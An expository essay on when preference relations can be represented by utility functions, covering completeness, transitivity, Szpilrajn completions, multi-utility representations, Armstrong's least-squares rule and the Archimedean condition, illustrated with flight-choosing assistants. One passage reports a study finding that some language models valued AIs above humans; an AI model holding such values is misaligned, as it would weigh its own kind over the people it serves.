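# From partial preferences to utility functions, and whether the reported preferences of AI systems fit one

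## Preference relations and the utility functions that represent them

A utility function assigns a number to every option in a set, with higher numbers for the options that a person, firm or machine prefers. Economists and decision theorists like utility functions because they turn a long list of comparisons into one quantity to maximise. But the preferences come first, and whether any utility function fits them depends on how orderly they are. Real preferences have gaps, sometimes contradict one another, and shift with the wording of the question.

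Economists once took utility to be an amount of pleasure and held that people prefer whatever yields more of it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) describes how the economist Vilfredo Pareto helped to overturn this view early in the twentieth century. He argued that social scientists should confine themselves to comparisons because nobody could measure pleasure accurately. Osborne and Rubinstein (2023), in *Models in Microeconomic Theory*, trace the formal definition of a preference relation to Ragnar Frisch in 1926, and the first study of when a utility function can represent one to Herman Wold in 1943.

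### Ranked and unranked pairs

Osborne and Rubinstein compare a preference relation to a completed questionnaire. For each pair of options x and y, the respondent ticks one of three boxes to say that they prefer x, prefer y, or find the two equally desirable. One relation is enough to record the answers: *weak preference*, written x ≽ y and read "x is at least as good as y". *Strict preference*, x ≻ y, means that x ≽ y holds and y ≽ x doesn't. *Indifference*, x ∼ y, means that both hold. If neither holds, x and y are *incomparable*, a case for which the questionnaire has no box.

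A relation ≽ is *transitive* if x ≽ z whenever x ≽ y and y ≽ z. It is *complete* if, for any x and y, x ≽ y or y ≽ x (or both), so that no two options are incomparable. A transitive relation that counts every option as at least as good as itself is a *preorder*, whether or not it is complete. Most people would call a complete preorder a ranking, with ties allowed.

The best-known argument for transitivity is the money pump. A stamp collector might prefer the red stamp to the blue, the blue to the green, and the green to the red, and be willing to pay 10 cents for each swap she likes. After three swaps, she would hold the stamp she started with and be 30 cents poorer. The argument assumes that she cares about money as well as stamps and finds each swap worth paying for, but many people still find it persuasive.

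Completeness is harder to defend, and the defence depends largely on what "preference" means. If preferring x just means choosing it, and the person has to choose, then completeness follows automatically, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) points out. Most philosophers instead take a preference to be a judgement that explains the choice, and a person may not have formed one. Plenty of sensible people, for example, have no view on whether it is better for two more people to learn to read or for two more people to reach the age of sixty.

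For example, a travel assistant, a program that picks flights for a client, compares four flights. Flight A costs €200 and takes 9 hours. Flight B costs €320 and takes 5 hours. A+ is the same as A but costs €190, and B+ is the same as B but costs €310. The assistant prefers A+ to A and B+ to B, since the cheaper flight in each pair takes just as long. These preferences form a preorder, since they don't link into a chain that could violate transitivity, but it is very incomplete because the other four of the six pairs are unranked.

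Now suppose an observer sees only that the assistant stalls between A and B. The assistant might rate them equally or have no ranking of them at all, and the *small-improvement test* separates the two cases. Assume A ∼ B. Since A+ ≽ A and A ≽ B, transitivity gives A+ ≽ B. If B ≽ A+ also held, then together with A ≽ B it would give A ≽ A+, which contradicts the assistant's strict preference for A+ over A. So A+ ≻ B, meaning that the assistant would prefer A with a €10 discount to B. But it doesn't rank A+ above B, so A and B are not equally good. Since it prefers neither of them, they are incomparable.

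By contrast, a second assistant adds €30 to the fare for every hour of travel and ranks flights by the total. A and B each come to €470, which is a real tie. If A's fare falls by €10, making it A+, the assistant prefers A+ to B.

The Small Improvement Argument, as the philosopher Ruth Chang later named it, goes back to the 1950s. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* traces a hint of it to Leonard Savage's work of 1954 and a full version to a 1958 paper by R. Duncan Luce, who credited it to Howard Raiffa. In Joseph Raz's example, a person chooses between a successful career as a lawyer and one as a clarinettist. Neither seems better, yet a slightly improved legal career doesn't seem better than the musical one either. Writers on value tend to call such pairs "incommensurable". Chang reserves "incomparable" for pairs with no positive relation between them. She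 thinks many hard cases are instead "on a par", a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal.

Others reject the conclusion. The careers may have a definite ranking that the chooser doesn't know. Or "better" may be vague, as "bald" is, so that one of the three ordinary relations holds but it is indeterminate which.

A more technical reply challenges the transitivity of indifference, on which the test depends. In a row of a thousand cups of coffee, each with one more grain of sugar than the last, nobody can taste the difference between neighbours, but everybody can taste the difference between the first cup and the last. If "indifferent" means "can't tell apart", then indifference isn't transitive. On this view, the travel assistant might have a number for each flight and just need a bigger difference before it registers a preference between flights of different lengths. According to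 the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, any finite set of preferences without cycles has a representation of this kind, with a threshold that varies from pair to pair. This makes the reply hard to refute but also rather uninformative, since nearly any pattern of missing preferences would fit.

### Why a complete ranking has a utility function

A utility function U *represents* a preference relation if x ≽ y holds exactly when U(x) ≥ U(y). No utility function represents the first travel assistant's preferences. One of U(A) and U(B) must be at least as large as the other, so U would imply a preference or a tie between A and B, and the assistant has neither. A cycle of strict preferences also rules out a utility function, because it would require an option's utility to be larger than itself. A preference relation must therefore be complete and transitive for a utility function to represent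 it.

For a finite set of options, they are also sufficient. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Theory of Choice* constructs a utility function by setting U(x) to the number of options y such that x ≽ y, including x itself.

This U represents the preference relation, meaning that x ≽ y exactly when U(x) ≥ U(y). If x ≽ y, then by transitivity x is at least as good as every option that y is at least as good as. Every option counted for y is therefore also counted for x, so U(x) ≥ U(y). If x ≽ y fails, then y ≽ x by completeness, so every option counted for x is also counted for y. But y itself is counted for y and not for x, so U(y) > U(x).

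The table applies the count to the second assistant, first with its charge of €30 an hour and then with a charge of €20.

| Flight | Fare | Hours | Total at €30 an hour | Count | Total at €20 an hour | Count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A+ | €190 | 9 | €460 | 4 | €370 | 4 |
| A | €200 | 9 | €470 | 2 | €380 | 3 |
| B+ | €310 | 5 | €460 | 4 | €410 | 2 |
| B | €320 | 5 | €470 | 2 | €420 | 1 |

Counting can fail when there are infinitely many options. Suppose the options are bank balances in whole euros, including debts, and more is better. Every balance has infinitely many balances below it, so every count is infinite and the counts can't rank the balances. Voorneveld and Weibull (2016), in *An Elementary Proof That Well-Behaved Utility Functions Exist*, replace the count with a sum of weights. The set of options must be *countable*, meaning that a list can cover all of it. The list can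 be in any order. The first option on it gets a weight of 1/2, the second 1/4, the third 1/8, and so on. U(x) is then the total weight of all options y such that x ≽ y.

The weights add up to 1, so every total is finite. The same proof works with "weight" in place of "count", because the one extra option y has positive weight. Voorneveld and Weibull teach this with a chocolate bar. They break it in two and put one piece on the first option, then break the remainder in two and put one piece on the second option, and so on. The utility of an option is the total amount of chocolate on it and on the options no better than it.

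The bank balances can be listed as 0, 1, −1, 2, −2 and so on. A balance of −1 gets 1/8 + 1/32 + … = 1/6. A balance of zero gets 1/2 more, for a total of 2/3, and a balance of one euro gets another 1/4, for a total of 11/12. Sets too large to list, such as all the points in a square, need a further condition.

### What the numbers don't tell yet

In the bank example, the step from −1 to 0 adds 1/2 and the step from 0 to 1 adds only 1/4. These amounts depend on the order of the list, so we can't conclude that getting out of debt matters twice as much as the next euro.

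If U represents a ranking and f is any strictly increasing function, then f(U(x)) also represents it, because f preserves every comparison. Conversely, suppose that U and V both represent the same ranking. Options with equal U are tied, so they have equal V. An option with a higher U is strictly preferred, so it has a higher V. V is therefore a strictly increasing transformation of U. A utility function built from a ranking alone is thus an *ordinal scale*, meaning that the order of its values is meaningful but their differences and ratios are not.

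The counts rank the flights but don't measure how much better one is than another. At €20 an hour, A is better than B+ by €30 and B+ is better than B by €10, but their counts differ by 1 in both cases. Osborne and Rubinstein prove the finite theorem by another method. They give the worst options the number 1, set them aside, give the worst of the remainder the number 2, and so on. At €30 an hour, their method gives the flights 1 and 2, while counting gives 2 and 4. Squaring the counts would give 4 and 16, and all three are correct utility functions for the same ranking.

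Averages of ordinal utilities are just as unreliable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares a pair of prospects with utilities 2 and 4 to a pair with utilities 0 and 5. With even chances, the first pair averages 3 and the second 2.5. Raising the 5 to 10 leaves the ranking of the four prospects unchanged, but the second pair then averages 5, more than the first pair's 3.

On a *cardinal scale*, ratios of differences have meaning, and the numbers are fixed once a zero and a unit are chosen. The classic way to construct one, which Frank Ramsey proposed in 1926 and John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern developed in 1944, uses *lotteries*, which are options that yield outcomes with stated probabilities. Suppose a traveller prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam. We offer her a lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam, and adjust the odds until she is indifferent between the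 lottery and a guaranteed trip to Bangkok. If she is indifferent at a 3/4 chance of Cardiff, then Bangkok lies three quarters of the way up the scale from Amsterdam to Cardiff. Its utility is 3/4 if Amsterdam is set at 0 and Cardiff at 1, or 4 if they are set at 1 and 5. The method assumes that she values a lottery at the probability-weighted average of the values of its prizes, which her ranking of the three cities does not guarantee.

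### Three meanings of "approximately"

Researchers now fit utility functions to the answers of language models and draw conclusions about the models' values. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked 23 models to choose between pairs of outcomes, answering only "A" or "B", and fitted utilities to the choices. They concluded that value systems had emerged in the models, including cases where a model valued AIs above humans. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026), utilities fitted to seven newer models predicted, on average, 94.4% of the choices kept out of the fitting. The fit is rarely perfect, so researchers usually claim that a model's preferences *approximate* a utility function, and people can mean quite different things by that.

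People who say that a model has a preference ranking may mean that a real ranking exists and each answer is a noisy reading of it. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) makes this precise for seven moral principles: the model has one fixed order, and each choice matches that order with probability at least 1/2 in a lenient version and at least 9/10 in a strict one. Noise alone can produce contradictions. If each answer is right nine times in ten, independently of the others, then comparing each pair of three options once will produce a cycle 9% of the time. A few cycles are therefore weak evidence against a ranking, but they should disappear if someone repeats the questions and takes the majority answers, so the claim is testable. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) describes noise around a single ranking as the working assumption of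 the existing literature and reports evidence against it.

There is also reason to doubt that people's preferences are transitive. Osborne and Rubinstein report on a questionnaire with 36 comparisons among nine holiday packages. Only 15% of about 1,300 respondents never violated transitivity. The median respondent gave inconsistent answers about six of the 84 possible sets of three packages. A quarter were inconsistent about a set in which two of the packages were the same weekend in Paris with the details listed in a different order. Almost everyone rated those two as equal, but many compared them differently with the third. If the order of the details biases people the same way each time, repeating the questions won't average out the effect.

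"Approximate" can also mean that the answers are accurate but cover only part of a ranking. For example, the travel assistant may have a complete ranking of flights, of which its client has seen only two comparisons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes gaps that more knowledge or reflection would close in exactly one way from gaps that could close in several ways, or in none. The answers are part of a definite ranking only if there is exactly one way to close the gaps. At €20 an hour A beats B, and at €40 an hour B beats A (€520 to €560). Both rates are consistent with everything the first assistant has revealed. Unless some fact about the assistant or its client fixes the rate, whoever picks one is making a decision for the client.

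The weakest claim is that the answers lie close to those some utility function would give, whether or not an underlying ranking exists. Testing this requires a measure of how far the answers are from that function's. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) studied language models' estimates of what a person would pay for various items. The difference between two of these amounts should equal the payment that would make the person indifferent to swapping one item for the other. They measured how far the answers deviated from the best-fitting utility function and concluded that no single function summarises them faithfully.

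The nearest ranking may not be unique, even when the distance to it is very small. The cycle x ≻ y, y ≻ z, z ≻ x becomes a ranking when any one of its three answers is reversed, so it is as close to a ranking as a cycle can be. But each reversal puts a different option on top.

*Incoherent Values?* (2026) raises a different worry, that a utility function may fit a fixed set of answers but fail when more answers are added. Suppose a model prefers A to B. A utility function can represent that one answer. But when asked about A+, a slightly better version of A, the model may prefer A+ to A and B to A+. The three answers then form a cycle, which no utility function can represent. The travel assistant avoids this cycle because it leaves A+ and B unranked, as a preorder allows.

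## How a partial ordering is completed, and what the completion adds

The first travel assistant has no utility function because it leaves pairs of flights unranked. Someone who needs a utility function anyway can fill in the missing pairs and then count, as before. A complete ranking that keeps every preference of the partial one is called a *completion*. Szpilrajn proved in *Sur l'extension de l'ordre partiel* (1930) that every ordering without ties has one, however many pairs it leaves unranked. Zeller and Stevens wrote a computer-checked proof in *Order Extension and Szpilrajn's Extension Theorem* (2019), and the current version, *Theory Szpilrajn*, covers all preorders.

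### Ranking one pair at a time

We pick two unranked options, x and y, and rank x above y. Transitivity then requires any option a that is at least as good as x (a ≽ x) to be at least as good as any option b that y is at least as good as (y ≽ b), so we add a ≽ b for every such pair.

These additions can't contradict an existing preference. Suppose we added a ≽ b although b ≻ a already held. Then y ≽ b, b ≻ a and a ≽ x all held already, so transitivity would have given y ≽ x, but x and y were unranked. A similar argument shows that the step creates no new ties.

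If we rank flight A above flight B, for example, we must also rank A+ above B, because A+ is better than A. That leaves A and A+ unranked against B+. Ranking A above B+ at the start would instead settle all four missing pairs at once, because it gives the complete ranking A+ ≻ A ≻ B+ ≻ B. With finitely many options, we can keep ranking an unranked pair and adding the rankings that follow from it until every pair is ranked.

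With infinitely many options the process may never end, so the proof uses Zorn's lemma, which is equivalent to the axiom of choice. The lemma is applied to the set of all preorders that keep the original preferences and add no new ties. If a collection of these preorders is such that, of any two, one extends the other, then pooling their comparisons gives a transitive relation. This is because a violation would involve just two comparisons, and some member of the collection already contains both. Zorn's lemma then provides a preorder in the set that can't be extended further. It has no unranked pairs, since ranking one would extend it. This proves that a completion exists but doesn't construct one.

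A completed preference over a countable set always has a real-valued utility function, but some complete rankings of uncountable sets have none. *Coordinate-Free Utility Theory* (Aryal, 2025) therefore goes too far in taking Szpilrajn's theorem to imply that any incomplete preference has at least one utility function.

### Which non-transitive preferences have a completion

Recorded preferences often aren't transitive because nobody asked about every pair. A questionnaire might show that someone prefers a to b and b to c, but include no comparison of a and c. The obvious completion adds a preference for a over c, but a cycle of strict preferences has no completion.

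In 1976 the economist Kotaro Suzumura showed that a relation has a completion exactly when it is *consistent*, meaning that no cycle of weak preferences contains a strict one. *Consistent Rationalizability* (Bossert, Sprumont and Suzumura 2003) describes this as the condition that any preference cycle involves "indifference only". If a cycle contained a strict preference, transitivity would force the completion to turn that preference into a tie or reverse it. If there is no such cycle, we can add every comparison that transitivity requires without losing a strict preference, and then apply Szpilrajn's theorem to the resulting preorder.

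A preference relation can have no completion even if it has no cycles made up entirely of strict preferences. Gorno and Monteiro (2025), in *Existence of Richter-Peleg Representation for General Preferences*, give an example in which a ∼ b, b ∼ c and c ≻ a. The two ties would make a and c equally good in any completion, which contradicts c ≻ a.

The thousand cups of coffee have the same problem if a researcher records "I can't tell these apart" as a tie. With neighbouring cups tied and the first cup recorded as better than the last, no completion exists. If the researcher instead leaves neighbouring cups unranked, the ordering can be completed, for example by ranking cups with less sugar higher.

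Suzumura's condition is equivalent to transitivity when a relation is complete, as *Theory Szpilrajn* also verifies, and is weaker only when some pairs are unranked. The weaker condition therefore doesn't help an experimenter who makes a respondent choose in every pair.

### Six ways to complete two preferences

The travel assistant's preferences form two chains, A+ ≻ A and B+ ≻ B. A completion without ties ranks all four flights, with A+ ahead of A and B+ ahead of B. Choosing which two of the four positions go to the A flights determines the whole ranking, so there are six such completions. If ties are allowed, there are 13.

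Some of the six correspond to a fixed charge for each hour of travel, added to the fare.

| Completion, best flight first | Charge per hour that produces it |
|---|---|
| A+, A, B+, B | Below €27.50 |
| A+, B+, A, B | Between €27.50 and €30 |
| B+, A+, B, A | Between €30 and €32.50 |
| B+, B, A+, A | Above €32.50 |
| A+, B+, B, A | None |
| B+, A+, A, B | None |

The last two would require a €10 discount to be worth more on one route than on the other. That may be odd, but it doesn't conflict with anything the assistant prefers. All six completions fit its two preferences, so the preferences give no reason to pick one over another.

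This is true of preorders in general. Szpilrajn's step can put either of two unranked options on top, so for every unranked pair, some completions rank it one way and some the other. All the completions therefore agree only on the original comparisons. Gorokhovik (2024), in *Internal structure and analytical representation of compatible preference relations*, proves a counterpart for strict preferences that respect addition and scaling on vector spaces.

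If we treat the six completions as equally likely, A+ is probably better than B, because it ranks higher in five of them. If we instead treat every hourly charge between €20 and €50 as equally likely, A+ beats B only when the charge is below €32.50, which is about 42% of the time. Both assumptions seem neutral, but they lead to booking different flights.

### What one function leaves out

Perhaps we can assign numbers without pretending that they capture everything. A *one-way utility*, which economists call a Richter–Peleg representation after Marcel Richter and Bezalel Peleg, has to satisfy two conditions:

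- if x ≻ y, then u(x) > u(y);
- if x ∼ y, then u(x) = u(y).

Unlike an ordinary utility function, it needn't satisfy the converses. A higher number may mean a preference or may mean nothing.

The earlier counting method produces a one-way utility even when the preorder has gaps. A+ is at least as good as two flights, itself and A, so it gets 2. A gets 1, B+ gets 2 and B gets 1. The numbers are in the right order within each chain. But A and B both get 1 although they aren't equally good, and A+ gets a higher number than B although the assistant doesn't prefer A+ to B.

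No single function can mark a pair as unranked, whatever numbers it assigns. Gorno and Monteiro show that on a countable set a one-way utility exists exactly when the relation is consistent, so its existence is evidence only that the preferences contain no cycles with a strict preference in them.

One-way utilities are still useful for making choices. Alcantud, Bosi and Zuanon (2015), in *Richter-Peleg multi-utility representations of preorders*, point out that an option with the highest one-way utility is always *undominated*, meaning that no available option is strictly preferred to it. This is because any strictly preferred option would have a higher utility. An agent that maximises a one-way utility will therefore never book A when A+ is available.

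It may, however, overlook other undominated options. Gorno and Monteiro prove that if a preorder has a one-way utility, then for each menu it has one whose top-scoring options are exactly the undominated ones. The function may have to change with the menu, as the flights illustrate. On a menu of A+ and B, neither dominates the other, so the function must give them the same number. The same is true of A and B+. But A+ must have a higher number than A, and B+ a higher number than B. A single function for both menus would therefore need u(A+) > u(A) = u(B+) > u(B) = u(A+), which is impossible.

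### Several functions can record the gaps

We can avoid the problem by using more than one function. In a *multi-utility representation*, x ≽ y holds exactly when every function in a set gives x at least as high a number as y. If one function gives x the higher number and another gives y the higher number, x and y are incomparable. Ok (2002), in *Utility representation of an incomplete preference relation*, studied representations by a list of utilities. Evren and Ok (2011), in *On the multi-utility representation of preference relations*, found that the requirements for a multi-utility representation are "surprisingly weak" unless the set of functions has to be finite. In a parallel theory for lotteries, the agent averages each function in the set over the possible outcomes.

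If the functions need not be continuous, every preorder has a multi-utility representation. For each option z, define an indicator function v_z that gives an option the number 1 if it is at least as good as z, and 0 otherwise. If x ≽ y, then by transitivity x ≽ z whenever y ≽ z, so no indicator gives x a lower number than y. Conversely, suppose no indicator gives x a lower number than y. The indicator v_y gives y the number 1, because y is at least as good as itself. It must therefore also give x the number 1, so x ≽ y.

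For the travel assistant this produces four functions:

| Flight | v for A+ | v for A | v for B+ | v for B | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A+ | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| A | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| B+ | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The sum of the indicators is the count from before. So the information about the gaps was there until we added the columns together.

Two functions are enough here, and they can be more natural ones. Each has the form u(x) = −price − k × hours, with k = 20 in one and k = 50 in the other.

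| Flight | k = 20 | k = 50 |
|---|---|---|
| A+ | −370 | −640 |
| A | −380 | −650 |
| B+ | −410 | −560 |
| B | −420 | −570 |

Both functions rank A+ above A and B+ above B. They disagree on the other four pairs, because both A flights rank above both B flights at €20 an hour and below them at €50 an hour. Together, the two functions reproduce the assistant's preferences exactly. *Partially Ordered Sets*, by Ben Dushnik and E. W. Miller, defines the dimension of a partial order as the smallest number of functions that realise it. One function would not be enough here, so this ordering has dimension two.

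Other pairs of rates also work, as long as one is below €27.50 and the other is above €32.50. Rates of €28 and €32 would both put A+ above B, which adds a preference the assistant doesn't have. Two sets of functions that agree on these flights can still disagree about a new one. Suppose an eight-hour flight costs €245, which is €45 more than A for an hour less. With rates of €20 and €50 it is incomparable to A, but with rates of €20 and €40 it is worse. A multi-utility representation adds no comparisons among the options it was built for, but we can't infer from it what the assistant would prefer among other options.

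### Armstrong's least-squares rule

Some projects still need a single utility function. Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, wanted to combine a person's many *partial preferences* into a utility function over entire histories of the world. *Some comments on Stuart Armstrong's Research Agenda v0.9* describes partial preferences as simple judgements that one thing is better than another, each tied to the mental model the person was using at the time.

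In one version, he treats each partial preference as a preorder over possible worlds. "The more people smile, the better", for example, compares worlds that differ only in the number of people smiling. The worlds then fall into separate chains, and he gives the worlds in each chain values 2 apart, centered on zero. A chain of four worlds gets −3, −1, 1 and 3, and a chain of three gets −2, 0 and 2. A world that the preference doesn't compare with any other gets 0.

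For preorders that branch, he uses a more general procedure:

1. Merge worlds that are equally good.
2. Link two worlds if one is better than the other and no world lies between them.
3. Split the worlds into groups connected by links.
4. In each group, choose utilities that minimise the sum of the squared differences across links. The differences must average 2, the utilities must add up to zero, and a better world must not have a lower utility than a worse one.

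The solution is unique, and on a simple chain it gives the even spacing above. The travel example shows how much of the solution comes from the preferences. The middle column below shows the result of applying the rule to the original four flights, and each of the other columns adds one more nine-hour flight at a different fare.

| Flight | With a €210 flight added | Original four | With a €180 flight added |
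|---|---|---|---|
| A+ | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| A | 0 | −1 | −2 |
| B+ | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Added flight | −2 | – | 2 |

The preferences determine only that A+ is above A and B+ is above B. The rule produces everything else in the middle column, including the tie between A and B. The resulting ranking matches that of someone who values each hour at €30, although nothing in the assistant's preferences implies that rate. Adding a worse nine-hour flight puts A above B, and adding a better one puts B above A, even though neither addition contains any information about how to trade money against time.

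Within one chain, the zero and the step size are harmless conventions, as on the Celsius scale, but they determine every comparison between chains. The even spacing also matters. If the added flight cost €199, it would be placed halfway between A+ and A, and saving €1 would count as much as saving €9.

Aryal argues that compressing incomplete preferences into one function either discards information or "forces arbitrary aggregation", and proposes keeping the whole set of admissible functions. For the four flights, that set consists of all functions that satisfy u(A+) ≥ u(A) and u(B+) ≥ u(B), and Armstrong's rule picks one of them.

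The general rule can even lose a strict preference, because it allows a better world to have the same utility as a worse one, so its result isn't always a one-way utility. In one example with 13 worlds, three mutually unranked worlds lie between a bottom world and a top world. A longer route from bottom to top passes through any of three more worlds, then x, then y, then any of another three. These eight worlds are unranked against the first three. Although y is strictly better than x, the least-squares solution gives them the same utility. The three short routes keep the top and bottom close together, and the rule fits the longer route between them by shrinking the step from x to y to zero.

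Commenters on Armstrong's proposal found related problems. One gave a separate example with two chains of worlds, A < B < C < D and X < Y < Z. The rule gives D a utility of 3 and Z a utility of 2. Suppose we add two worlds that differ from X only in the position of a single atom, and the person very slightly prefers X to both and one of them to the other. The second chain now has five worlds, so Z's utility rises to 4 and exceeds D's.

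Armstrong replied that all the comparisons within one partial preference are supposed to have equal weight. The very weak ones would belong to a separate partial preference with a very low weight, so they wouldn't affect D and Z. The commenter asked whether this just postponed the work until the partial preferences had to be combined. Armstrong agreed that it did, and said that without further information the only reasonable way to combine them was to weight them and add them up. His reply answers the objection to the example, but it relies on weights that a preorder doesn't contain.

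Another commenter worried about preferences that apply in very different circumstances. Someone might want more social connection when everyone's basic needs are met, and a good safety net when living in extreme poverty. These judgements form two chains, each centred on zero, so the good worlds and the terrible ones have the same average utility. Armstrong proposed adding a third preference, that extreme poverty is worse than having one's needs met. This is a sensible repair, but it requires someone to notice that the comparison is missing.

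The first commenter also suggested dividing each squared difference by the strength of the preference. On a chain, this makes the steps proportional to the strengths, so a preference about one atom would get a tiny step. Armstrong liked the idea, and *Categorial preferences and utility functions* develops it by assuming that the data include some information about the strength of preferences as well as their direction.

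A partial ranking of preference strengths cannot always be completed. Pivato (2012), in *Multiutility representations for incomplete difference preorders*, studied judgements that one change is a bigger improvement than another, when some pairs of changes are unranked. He showed by counterexample that Szpilrajn's theorem, which guarantees that any partial ordering can be completed, has no general counterpart for these judgements.

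Armstrong has since marked this version of his model obsolete. In *Full toy model for preference learning*, he imagines asking a robot about its preferences in many phrasings. The robot doesn't always give the same preference the same weight, so each partial preference has a mean weight and a standard deviation.

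## Rankings that real numbers cannot represent, and the Archimedean condition

Completing a preference fills in every missing pair, but the resulting ranking may still have no utility function. The ranking may have too many separate levels to fit on the real number line, or one difference in value may be infinitely large compared with another. People often confuse the two problems because a strict order of priority can cause both, but a ranking with only the second problem may still have an ordinal utility function.

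### Too many levels

The weighted sum from the bank-balance example works for any countable set of options, meaning one that we can list. For a larger set, it may be enough to list some of the options. A set Z of options is *order-dense* if, whenever x ≻ y, some z in Z satisfies x ≽ z ≽ y. The economist Gerard Debreu studied this condition in 1954. A complete preorder has a utility function exactly when it has a countable order-dense set.

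To construct U, we give the landmarks weights of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. U(x) is the sum of these weights, with each weight counted twice if x is better than the landmark, once if they tie, and not at all if x is worse. If x ≻ y, some landmark z lies between them or ties with one of them. Since z can't tie with both, its weight is counted more times for x than for y. No landmark's weight is counted fewer times for x than for y, so U(x) > U(y).

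Conversely, suppose a utility function exists. For each interval with rational endpoints that contains the utility of some option, we pick one such option. There are only countably many of these intervals, and the options we pick separate every strictly ranked pair that has a third option strictly between them. The utilities of any other strictly ranked pair are the endpoints of a gap. The gaps don't overlap and each contains a rational number, so there are only countably many, and adding an option from the edge of each keeps the set of picked options countable.

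A *lexicographic* order compares options on one feature and uses the next feature only to break ties, as a dictionary does with letters. On the unit square, (a, b) ≻ (c, d) if a > c, or if a = c and b > d. This ranking is complete and transitive, but it has no utility function.

Suppose a utility function U represented this ranking. On the vertical line at a, the top point ranks above the bottom point, so U(a, 1) > U(a, 0), and we can pick a rational number q(a) between the two. If a > c, every point on the line at a ranks above every point on the line at c. So q(a) > U(a, 0) > U(c, 1) > q(c), and the two lines have different rational numbers. But there are uncountably many vertical lines and only countably many rational numbers, so U can't exist.

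A utility function can't represent this ranking because each of uncountably many lines in the square would need its own separate interval of real numbers. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) points out that the square has exactly as many points as the real line, so the number of options isn't the problem.

Debreu's continuity theorem gives a condition that is easier to check. A preference is *continuous* if small changes in the options can't suddenly reverse it. Formally, if every option in a sequence converging to x is at least as good as y, then x is at least as good as y, and the same holds with "at most as good". If finitely many real numbers describe each option, every complete, transitive and continuous preference has a continuous utility function. The theorem extends to any space of options that is connected (all in one piece) and separable (some countable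 set of points comes arbitrarily close to every point).

The lexicographic order isn't continuous. The points (1/2 + 1/n, 0) all rank above (1/2, 1), however large n is, but their limit (1/2, 0) ranks below it. Continuity is sufficient for a utility function to exist, but not necessary. If a travel assistant adds €50 to the cost of any flight longer than eight hours, its preferences jump at eight hours, but a utility function can still represent them.

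Suppose another travel assistant always takes the shorter flight and breaks ties by choosing the lower fare. If airlines schedule flights in whole minutes and set fares in whole euros, the possible flights form a countable set, so this assistant has a utility function. If no fare reaches €10,000, one such function is −10,000 × minutes − fare.

### Infinite differences in value

If fares have no ceiling, that formula fails, because a large enough fare outweighs a minute. The weighted sum over a list still works, so the assistant still has an ordinal utility function. But that function can't also measure how much the assistant cares about each euro. Suppose five-hour flights cost €200, €201, €202 and so on, and each extra euro is equally bad. The assistant prefers every one of these flights to a six-hour flight at €200. If utility fell by the same amount with each euro, it would eventually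 drop below the utility of the six-hour flight. A function that ranks the flights correctly must therefore fall by amounts that shrink toward zero.

These flights are a *standard sequence*, a series of options equally spaced in value. The *Archimedean condition* for standard sequences is that any such sequence that stays between two options has finitely many members, so enough equal steps will get past any option. It is named after Archimedes, who assumed that a length added to itself enough times exceeds any other length. Alexander (2020), in *The Archimedean trap*, notes that Archimedes restricted the assumption to lengths, areas and volumes.

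The condition for lotteries compares probabilities instead of steps. We write pA + (1 − p)C for a lottery that yields A with probability p and C otherwise. If A ≻ B ≻ C, there must be probabilities p and q, strictly between 0 and 1, such that

pA + (1 − p)C ≻ B ≻ qA + (1 − q)C.

The first preference means that C isn't so bad that the slightest chance of it spoils the lottery. The second means that A isn't so good that the slightest chance of it is worth any risk of C.

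Three outcomes are enough to violate the Archimedean condition. Suppose a traveller prefers arriving tonight to arriving tomorrow, and arriving tomorrow to dying in a crash, and won't accept any chance of a crash to arrive sooner. The numbers 3, 2 and 1 represent her ranking of the outcomes, but no numbers have probability-weighted averages that match her choices between lotteries.

### Where the von Neumann–Morgenstern proof uses the condition

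Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that preferences between lotteries can be represented by the average of a utility function if and only if they are complete, transitive and Archimedean and satisfy *independence*. Independence means that mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery in the same proportions doesn't change the preference between them. The resulting utility is a cardinal scale.

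The proof is easiest with finitely many outcomes. Let b be the best and w the worst, with b ≻ w, and let m(p) be the lottery that yields b with probability p and w otherwise.

1. By independence, m(p) gets better as p rises.
2. For each outcome x, there is a probability p at which x ∼ m(p). We define u(x) to be that probability.
3. By independence, we can replace each prize in a lottery with the equivalent mixture of b and w. A lottery that yields each outcome x with probability q(x) is then as good as m(p), where p is the sum of q(x)u(x). This sum is the lottery's average utility, and by step 1 a higher sum means a better lottery.

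Step 2 uses the Archimedean condition. The claim is trivial if x ties with b or w, so suppose b ≻ x ≻ w. Then x is better than m(0) and worse than m(1). Let p* be the point where the preference switches, defined as the least upper bound of the probabilities p at which x is better than m(p).

If m(p*) were better than x, we would have m(p*) ≻ x ≻ w. By the Archimedean condition, we could then mix a little more of w into m(p*) and still have something better than x, so the change would come below p*. If x were better than m(p*), we could likewise mix in a little more of b and still have something worse than x, so the change would come above p*. Both cases are impossible, so by completeness x ∼ m(p*). Many textbooks skip this argument by assuming that a break-even probability exists, an axiom they call *continuity*.

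The table gives one traveller's break-even probabilities, with arriving tonight as the best outcome and arriving next week as the worst.

| Arrival | Chance of arriving tonight that is equally good |
|---|---|
| Tonight | 1 |
| Tomorrow morning | 0.9 |
| Tomorrow evening | 0.6 |
| Next week | 0 |

A standby ticket gives the traveller even chances of arriving tonight or tomorrow evening. She regards tomorrow evening as equivalent to a 60% chance of tonight and a 40% chance of next week, so the ticket is as good to her as an 80% chance of tonight (50% plus 60% of 50%) and a 20% chance of next week. Its utility is 0.8, so she would rather arrive tomorrow morning for certain.

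We can put a crash on the same scale. Suppose she is indifferent between arriving tomorrow morning for certain and taking a flight tonight with a 1 in 10 million chance of crashing. If u is the utility of a crash, then 0.9 = 0.9999999 + 0.0000001u, so u = −999,999, which is very low but finite.

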